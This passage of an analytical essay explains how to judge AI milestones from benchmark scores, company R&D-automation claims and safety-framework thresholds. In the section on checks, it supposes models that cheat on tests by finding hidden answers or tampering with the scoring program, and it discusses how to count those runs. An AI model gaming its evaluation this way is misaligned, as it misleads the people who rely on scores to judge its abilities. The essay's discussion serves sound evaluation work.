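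Some researchers consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics. A high score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that they had been trained on some of the original questions.

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 benchmark papers and answered 21 questions about each.

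| Feature of the benchmark paper | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Uses a contested definition (of those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Tests complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gives uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
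| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The human baseline matters most for milestones because so many of them involve a comparison with human performance. About two-thirds of these papers include no human baseline, so a judge would have to find the human score elsewhere or measure it.

The percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that had two reviewers, the reviewers agreed only moderately well. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and anything from 2025 or later. It still shows that publication at a good conference isn't enough to make a benchmark's name trustworthy.

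### Judging an ability by its links to other measures

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben proposes a more demanding standard in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A nomological network, an idea the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl introduced in 1955, maps how an ability should relate to particular tasks and to other abilities. Researchers draw the map before building the test, then check whether the scores fit it.

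For reasoning, Freiesleben starts with a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, in which reasoning combines narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence, working through a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. Reasoning should also correlate with other abilities, such as working memory. A model that continues sequences very well but can't plan has therefore passed only a test of sequence continuation, even if its developer calls it a reasoning test.

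Freiesleben considers two alternatives. The first is that a test is valid only if the ability exists inside the system and causes the scores. He thinks this is too demanding, because researchers have so far traced only fairly narrow behaviours to particular parts of a language model. The second is to judge whether a score justifies the specific conclusion someone draws from it. He finds this useful but thinks it helps little in defining "reasoning".

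How to judge a milestone from a benchmark score depends on how fully the milestone is specified. If its terms describe the task in full, the judge only has to ask whether the score justifies concluding that the system can do that task. If the milestone is just "AI can reason", the judge needs something like Freiesleben's map of how abilities relate. Freiesleben acknowledges that abilities may fit together differently in a language model than in a person, so a broken link could mean that the map is wrong.

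In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested links of this kind. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that gave unusable rankings, and compared how the models ranked on the rest. If the benchmarks' names were accurate, a model that ranked high on one reasoning test should rank high on other reasoning tests, and rankings on reasoning tests should match rankings on other kinds of tests less closely.

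Model rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test often matched as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests. This looks like the jangle fallacy, in which two names refer to much the same thing. Safety tests showed signs of the jingle fallacy, in which one name refers to different things, because rankings on benchmarks that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often correlated only weakly.

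One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

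Across the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same scoring format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did.

These results don't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability, because better models tend to be better at everything and Desai and colleagues didn't remove that general factor. Weak links between safety tests may also mean that "bias" covers several real things. Still, when a company announces records in reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, a judge should be careful about counting them as three pieces of evidence, because they may all reflect one improvement.

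### Eight checks on a score

Even a valid test can produce a score that is irrelevant to whether the milestone was reached. These checks are ordered roughly from those about the test itself to those about the people who ran it.

| Check | What the judge needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Task set | Whether the score covers the same version and the same items as the milestone |
| Harness | Which tools, memory and instructions the model had |
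| Attempts | How many tries it had, and who or what picked the best one |
| Cost | What the run cost, and what a person would have cost |
| Contamination | Whether the model had met the items or their answers in training |
| Faulty items | How many correct answers the scoring rejects |
| Cheating | How the testers counted runs in which the model broke the rules |
| Tester | Who ran the test, and what they stood to gain |

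**Task set.** FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is on the original 50 problems, and the second is on the 43 in Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

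The correction can't account for most of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors as the whole collection, and the best model at launch had answered every faulty problem correctly but received no credit, its corrected score would still have been only about 47%. The correction matters much more for a forecast such as "90% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026", because wrong answer keys in the original set might have made 90% impossible even for a perfect mathematician. A judge should accept the corrected set if the forecast's terms refer to the benchmark as its owner maintains it. If the terms specify the original 50 problems, Astra's score is good evidence of ability but doesn't strictly meet them.

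ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference between the scores is not a gain over time.

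Which score to use depends on the purpose. The foundation treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure, so it is the one to compare with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% from July. If a milestone permits any software around the model, 99.9% counts, because somebody built a system that did the task. If it requires the model to work without software from its own developer, only 62.7% counts. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, which is true only on the harness that produced the 99.9% score.

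Less visible differences in set-up matter too. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of an earlier project, HELM, which had shown its models a few worked examples before each question. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation fell to 0.25 on four that required answers in an exact format. Only three models appeared in both projects, so the numbers are rough, but formatting alone may have changed which model looked best.

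**Attempts.** If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time on one try has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

| Success on one try | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 72% |
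| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

The formula applies to a single problem, but a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average score is 5% with one try and 33% with ten, whereas applying the formula to the 5% average would give 40%. A judge also can't use the formula to work out a single-attempt score from a published multi-attempt score. OpenAI's model o3 scored 71.7% on a coding benchmark with five attempts per problem. If every problem were equally hard, that would imply 22% on a single attempt, which is far too low for a leading model when others were scoring about 62%. o3 probably solved most problems either nearly every time or hardly ever.

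What the score shows also depends on how the best attempt is chosen. If evaluators choose it using the benchmark's answer key, the score shows that at least one attempt was correct, but a user without the key would still have to find that attempt. The score is closer to what a user would get if the system picks its own answer before anyone checks.

A developer with enough money can buy more attempts or longer reasoning, so a milestone about replacing human work needs a spending limit. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey that had such a limit. They listed o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they could only estimate whether the run had cost less than a human expert. A milestone about whether AI can solve the problems at all doesn't need a spending limit.

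A benchmark score can be too high because the model has seen the answers (contamination), or too low because the test rejects correct answers (faulty items). SWE-bench Verified has both problems. It consists of 500 real requests to fix or improve public software projects, and hidden tests check each solution.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from a coding benchmark that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

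That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer could score at most about 84%. In its own runs, Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point, so models must have passed some of the faulty tests. Those tests may reject only certain correct solutions, or the models may have memorized the original fixes. Either way, a difference of a few points near the top of the scale is poor evidence of programming skill.

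Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10% and doubted that faulty questions were keeping scores at about 80%. In September 2026 it rated the benchmark "Flawed". A judge who switches to a newer coding test, such as SWE-bench Pro, also needs an audit of its questions, because a harder benchmark can have the same faults.

**Cheating.** A model may find the hidden answers or tamper with the program that scores it. Suppose it tries 20 tasks, solves eight honestly, fails eight and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers drop those four tasks. If the milestone requires more than half, the model reaches it only when cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the milestone is about doing the work as asked. Dropping the tasks overstates the model's ability if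 it cheated because it couldn't solve them, and understates it if it could have solved them but cheated because that was easier.

One model can have several published results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three time horizons and said the figures were not robust. If all three are above a milestone's threshold, the uncertainty may not matter much. If the threshold lies between them, the judge has to leave the verdict open unless the milestone's terms give a reason to choose one. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so those tasks can't settle whether a model has reached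 a milestone set at a 40-hour working week.

A benchmark score can depend on who ran the test. In autumn 2025, the best result on SWE-bench Verified's official leaderboard was about 75%, while Anthropic was reporting 82%. A commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) explained that the leaderboard gives every model the same set-up, whereas companies use their own. The company's figure can still be accurate, but it may show how the model performs with its developer's best set-up.

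It also matters whether the developer had access to the benchmark's questions. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and, as Binksmith and colleagues note, had the problems and solutions for all but 50 questions, which Epoch AI held back. This access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the questions, but a judge who is worried that it did can ask for the score on the held-back questions alone.

### Does the best of 128 attempts count?

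METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code, and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's reference solution. In the 2025 survey, 421 people forecast the best score an AI system would reach by the end of the year.

When the survey opened, the leading result was 0.61, from a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had 128 separate attempts of up to 30 minutes at each task, and automatic scoring selected the best. Binksmith and colleagues ruled that this result met the resolution criteria. Because the question was about the highest score and had no pass mark, the ruling meant that the result was eligible.

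Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks*, a prediction market on the same question, allows a system to use any technique that doesn't give it a systematic unfair advantage over the human participants, provided the computing costs no more than paying a person to reach the same level. It explains that people who took RE-Bench could see their scores as they worked, so letting the system keep its best-scoring attempt was not a clear advantage.

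The same survey rejected o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which was the best of five attempts. Software engineers don't normally have the hidden tests when they fix a problem, so a model that gets five chances at those tests has help that they lack. The two rulings are consistent because both depend on what the humans could see, not on the number of attempts.

The RE-Bench ruling can still be disputed. The model's attempts add up to as much as 64 hours per task, while a typical human run lasts eight hours. The model starts afresh 128 times and keeps its best result, whereas a person improves one solution and can get stuck. People also do better with extra tries. The best of eight human runs averaged 1.27, while the median single run scored 0.66.

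The cost figures give only a partial answer. The model's run cost about $1,300 and the median human's about $1,500, but the human scored slightly higher. Human costs also depend on whom the testers hire. Eight model runs cost about $10,000, while a human at the 90th percentile scored 1.22 in a single run, probably for much less.

The ruling was correct on the question's terms, which explicitly allowed the technique. The technique also suits this kind of work, because a company that wants faster code can measure the speed of 128 versions and keep the fastest. The result is much weaker evidence for a milestone such as "an AI system can replace a research engineer", since many research decisions can't be scored instantly. Epoch AI similarly says that tasks across the benchmark are "clean" and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code.

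The survey's final resolution was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, but that result covered only five of the seven tasks the question specified. Traders on Manifold bet on ranges, and 1.13 falls in the range from 1.0 to 1.2. The average over all seven tasks would also fall in that range if the two missing tasks averaged between about 0.68 and 1.37. That is plausible but not certain, so a judge should record 1.13 as an estimate.

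### Did AI 2027's benchmark forecasts come true?

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that by mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast didn't specify the number of attempts.

*Checking in on AI-2027* judged in October 2025 that the predictions had come true about a month late. Its main evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September, scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on OSWorld-Verified. A few days later, an agent that used GPT-5 and ten runs per task scored 70% on OSWorld-Verified.

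A commenter objected that the 82% relied on many parallel attempts. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many, though the company had used up to 256 on another test. The cost might exceed that of a human engineer. Anthropic used its own scoring model to select an answer, and the commenter suspected this model might not work on other kinds of software. The post's author replied that benchmarks measure capability, not cost, and that no amount of money would have bought such a result a year earlier.

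The author has the better argument about the number of attempts. AI 2027 forecast what agents would score, and an agent that tries several solutions and submits one is still an agent. Anthropic's system also chose its answer without using the hidden tests, so the objection to o3's best-of-five result doesn't apply. But the forecast was still wrong even if this score counts, because AI 2027 predicted 85% in mid-2025 and the system scored 82% in late September.

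The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast more strictly. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, as the best actual score for mid-2025 and calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. It leaves out the higher multi-attempt scores without explaining why. One likely reason is that Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, also worked on the survey that accepted only single attempts.

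But its comparison may mix single-attempt and multi-attempt scores. The AI Futures Project says the forecast started from 72%, which looks like o3's best-of-five result of 71.7%. If so, the forecast was for a 13-point rise from a multi-attempt score. The actual rise fell short on either measure, at 2.5 points using a single-attempt score and about eight using the multi-attempt scores of about 80% that Anthropic was reporting by then.

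Epoch AI's account of the 2025 survey has the same difficulty. It uses o3's 71.7% as the score at the time of the later forecasts, although the survey had excluded that result. The score at the end of the year was 80.9%, which is nine points above o3's score and 19 points above the best single-attempt score of December 2024.

The OSWorld dispute arose because AI 2027 referred to the original OSWorld, whereas the post used its corrected successor, OSWorld-Verified. The author argued that the two were interchangeable, since skilled people score about 70% on both. The commenter pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the old test and 36% on the new one. The author replied that OpenAI's Operator had scored lower on the new test, dropping from 38% to 31%. The commenter then withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than forecast.

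The two versions of the test aren't interchangeable when a score is close to the target. Switching versions raised one of these two models' scores by eight points and lowered the other's by seven, and Sonnet 4.5 was only three points short of the target. A judge could say that agents passed 65% on the successor test in October 2025, but it is unclear whether any had passed 65% on the original by then.

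A small correction can also reverse a conclusion about whether AI has reached human level. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld result of 2025 as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. Computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks before averaged 72.4% on the original test. The correction therefore moved AI from about six points below the students to ahead of them by less than one task.

### When a benchmark is saturated

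A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after Astra's result. When a benchmark is saturated, people disagree about whether AI has reached the milestone or the test was never a good one.

Those who say the milestone was met can point out that the objections came late, as they often do with the AI effect. Mathematicians designed FrontierMath to be extremely hard, and experts who looked at the problems agreed that it was. Someone who accepted low scores in 2025 as proof of AI's limits can't fairly dismiss high scores on the same test in 2026.

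Some tests did turn out to measure less than their names suggested. The reading tests that Mitchell discussed had shortcuts, and GSM8K scores fell when researchers tested models on new questions. These criticisms also appeared after models had done well, because researchers often can't see a shortcut until a system has used it. A late objection can therefore be right if the critic has evidence of this kind.

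The two sides often argue about different milestones. The forecast "An AI system will score 90% on Tier 4" is about a test, while "AI will do research mathematics" is about an ability. A score of 90% fulfills the first forecast but is one piece of evidence for the second, so a judge should also look for other results expected from a system with that ability.

Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, but in the same season it proved or disproved only two of 68 open Erdős conjectures in Epoch AI's official run. The comparison isn't exact, because the conjectures required complete machine-checked proofs within a fixed budget, while Tier 4 problems already have known answers. Still, it makes the Tier 4 score much better evidence that AI can find answers to very hard problems than that it can do most of a research mathematician's work. Forecasters who want to track progress toward doing that work now need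 another test, because even a better model could hardly score higher than Astra on Tier 4.

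## Comparing the milestones that AI companies define for themselves

Benchmarks can't show how much of a research team's work AI has taken over. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports on automating their own research. Each company chooses its own milestone and how to measure it, and outsiders can rarely repeat the measurement.

The general label, "AI R&D automation", is broad. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D). Companies met that definition some time ago. At the other extreme is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, that it had not reached this stage. The milestones that companies announce fall between these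 two.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) traces this milestone to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company declared the goal met in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By "research intern" the company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks while people direct it. Some of these tasks would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

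OpenAI's definition does not require two things that people expect of a human intern: learning on the job and noticing when a task makes no sense. It also sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help, so a system could meet it while failing often or needing frequent correction.

OpenAI did publish some evidence of how well its agents perform. It used an AI classifier to judge whether they had completed tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition.

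That doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since interns need help too. But a forecaster who predicted that AI would work alone for days at a time shouldn't count the announcement as confirmation.

OpenAI also reports that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not whether they could replace three-quarters of the staff. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total.

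Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and attendance has fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours. This finding sounds less impressive but may be better evidence. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over these requests, which suggests that agents are solving problems researchers used to need a colleague for. However, high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

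### The share of research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic measures the automation of its research with an index. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates different kinds of R&D work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

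In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds. "Leads" also overstates the role of a system that waits for a prompt. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would find the problem itself, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution. Many people would expect a research leader to do at least the first two. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

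The two companies may also use different labels for the same capability. OpenAI's research intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction, which sounds like AL3 or AL4. Anthropic has not announced a "research intern", but Claude may have met OpenAI's definition before OpenAI's system did. The index doesn't record how long the tasks would take a person, so a judge would need that information from Anthropic.

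### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that causes a sustained doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September 2026 Anthropic had not found that this had happened, but its position changed within two months.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's documents. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

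Both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus describes where the company expects its research to go. But they lead to different verdicts. A forecast that Anthropic would declare the threshold met by the end of 2026 has come true, while a forecast that a released Anthropic model would meet it by then has not, at least on the company's own assessment of Mythos 5.2.

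An outside estimate of the pace also comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause.

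Whether 1.9 is close enough to a doubling depends partly on what caused the increase. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. For a judge who requires AI to cause the whole doubling, the central estimate is too low, but the upper end of the interval is high enough.

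METR warns that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Allowing for these doubts, METR puts the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times.

The result also depends on the choice of models. METR included several newer ones that Anthropic had not released, and Infobae reports that this is why METR's figure was higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Someone who followed only public releases would have underestimated the pace.

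Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so few people can check METR's reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's defence that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would for a published experiment. METR's involvement is still an improvement on Anthropic's earlier evidence. In February 2026, the company's case that risks from automated R&D were low rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way.

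### The milestones side by side

The AI Futures Project's milestone, the automated coder, is much more demanding. It is an AI system so useful that the leading developer "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". No company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to infer what the company would do. Kokotajlo estimates that by then AI would be making coding about 20 times as fast.

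The last row of the table covers METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR gave three time horizons and called none of them robust.

| Milestone or measure | Task length | Human role | Success rate | Who measured | What is said to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Up to a few days | Sets and directs the work | None in the definition | OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
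| Work that Claude leads | Not stated | Gives a high-level prompt and supervises | None; 26% is a share of the work | Anthropic, using its own models | Faster AI development that is harder to understand or control |
| Anthropic's twofold acceleration | None; it concerns the pace of progress | Any | None | Anthropic, with a separate estimate by METR | New safety and security measures |
| AI Futures Project's automated coder | All of a company's coding | Not needed for coding | None; it depends on the company's preference | Nobody has reported it as met | Faster progress in AI research |
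| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Three different time horizons | None during the task | Usually 50% | METR | No firm conclusion |

All five rows could be true at once. An AI system can do well-defined tasks with some help, lead a quarter of another company's research and speed up progress considerably, while the company still needs its engineers.

Claude could lead only 26% of the work while the pace of research nearly doubled, if AI also sped up the rest. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and Claude now does 26 days' worth of it instantly. The project would then take 74 days, which is only 1.35 times as fast. To finish in 50 days, people would have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast, which is plausible with AI collaborating on most of it. This is only a rough check, because it treats the index's share of work as a share of time and assumes that the stages follow one another.

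By the same arithmetic, large individual gains don't speed up the whole company by as much. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that using its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because the answers took little effort. Even if the estimates were accurate, other steps would limit the speed of research. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

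Two of the claims behind the table conflict with an outside assessment. The first is Anthropic's view over the summer that it had not reached its threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but it thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR did not find that the threshold had definitely been crossed, but it and Anthropic were judging the same models at the same date, so different definitions of a milestone can't explain their disagreement.

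The second conflict is over whether OpenAI's agents have been getting better at real research tasks.

### Two case studies and a disputed chart

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on its own researchers' tasks as flat, while OpenAI describes success rates on these tasks as generally rising. Both cover the same months, so anyone deciding between the two readings has to look at how OpenAI charted the results.

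OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If agents became more likely to produce work that nobody could easily grade, the chart would not show this, whether the change was good or bad. Like Newman's count of open software requests, the success rate can stay flat while agents improve, because researchers give them harder problems. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because one six-hour task can be much harder than another.

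Naam's reading is therefore a good reason not to infer rapid improvement from this chart, but it doesn't show that the agents stopped improving. OpenAI could test for improvement better by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks with the same amount of help.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied a harder kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

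This is useful evidence because the agents couldn't look up a published answer and the judges knew the questions well. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, since an open-ended research question isn't a well-defined task. It suggests that in mid-2026 agents had gone further in research engineering than in research as a whole. A forecast that AI would "do AI research" could therefore look right to someone judging the code but wrong to someone judging the conclusions.

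Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. The agents also used earlier models than GPT-6 Astra or those METR examined at Anthropic in the autumn, so the rejections don't establish what the newest systems can do. Still, METR's interviews are consistent with the rejections. Anthropic's staff said research was advancing mainly with AI assistance, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

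### "Reached", "treated as reached" and "cannot rule out"

AI companies also announce milestones in their safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The companies word the verdicts in these frameworks carefully, but other people often drop the careful wording when they repeat them.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI has used three different verdicts for these levels in 2026.

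In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. This was a decision about safeguards and left open whether the model had the capability. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. This was an even weaker claim, because a company may be unable to rule something out only because it hasn't tested enough. On 1 September, it named Astra as its first model to reach Critical.

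OpenAI did not assert that a model had the capability until its September statement. The August statement would therefore not prove a forecast that an OpenAI model would reach Critical by the end of August. The judge might still resolve the forecast as correct later if it dates the capability's arrival rather than OpenAI's confirmation, because Astra could have had the capability before OpenAI confirmed it.

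Anthropic has two levels for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In May 2025, before it used these names, the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution against help with known weapons, although it hadn't established that the model needed them.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Someone who read only one of these statements might wrongly conclude that the model had crossed CB-2 or that it was harmless.

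A precautionary label is weak evidence that a forecast capability has arrived, because a company can apply the label even when it thinks the model probably lacks the capability. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does this for ten models and its estimates are accurate, about two of them will have the capability. A judge who counted all ten as having reached the milestone would be wrong about roughly eight of them.

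The safeguards could still be worth having for every model. If a dangerous model without safeguards would cause an expected $1 billion of damage, a 20% chance that a model is dangerous means an expected loss of $200 million. Safeguards that prevent this for $50 million are a good investment, even though about eight models in ten would turn out not to need them. Waiting for proof of danger would save $50 million on each of those eight but risk an expected $1 billion of damage from each of the other two.

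OpenAI's own figures suggest that such a precaution can disrupt research less than it seems to. After the company restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power it allocated to training experiments with that class of model fell by 59.2% in a week. Its researchers lost access to their best model for some experiments, but OpenAI found that work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

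Anthropic's November 2026 announcement needs similar care, even though it uses the word "met". The company based its verdict on models it expects to build, so the announcement is partly a forecast. A judge can count it as evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but shouldn't record it as a demonstration by an existing model.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier summarised such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He said that it could work on its own for weeks, that millions of copies could run at once, and that each might work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

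Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, turns this into something a judge could check. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, inferred that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

- run virtually all AI R&D without human help, at least as fast as people do it;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
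- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood would consider the forecast clearly false if AI systems could obviously do none of these by the start of July 2027. Some outcomes would leave the forecast neither clearly true nor clearly false. For example, AI that had taken over AI R&D but still struggled with biology would not match Anthropic's description, but Redwood's rule would not make the forecast clearly false.

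Anthropic never gave a firm probability. Some of its statements sounded like more than 50% and others like a mere possibility, so Redwood assumed about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was around 6%.

To test Anthropic's forecast before 2027, Redwood worked backwards to the events that should happen earlier if the forecast was right. It did this by compressing the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to 60% of its original length. Anthropic did not write or endorse these intermediate events, so if one did not happen on time, that would count against a smooth path to powerful AI but would not prove the forecast wrong.

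| Redwood's date | Expected event | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day; engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Task length roughly met on Redwood's conversion; speed-up uncertain |
| June 2026 | AI usually completes two-week tasks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast | Not shown |
| September 2026 | AI usually completes tasks of many months; engineers work about 5 times as fast | Not shown, and doubtful |
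| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering | Not yet due |
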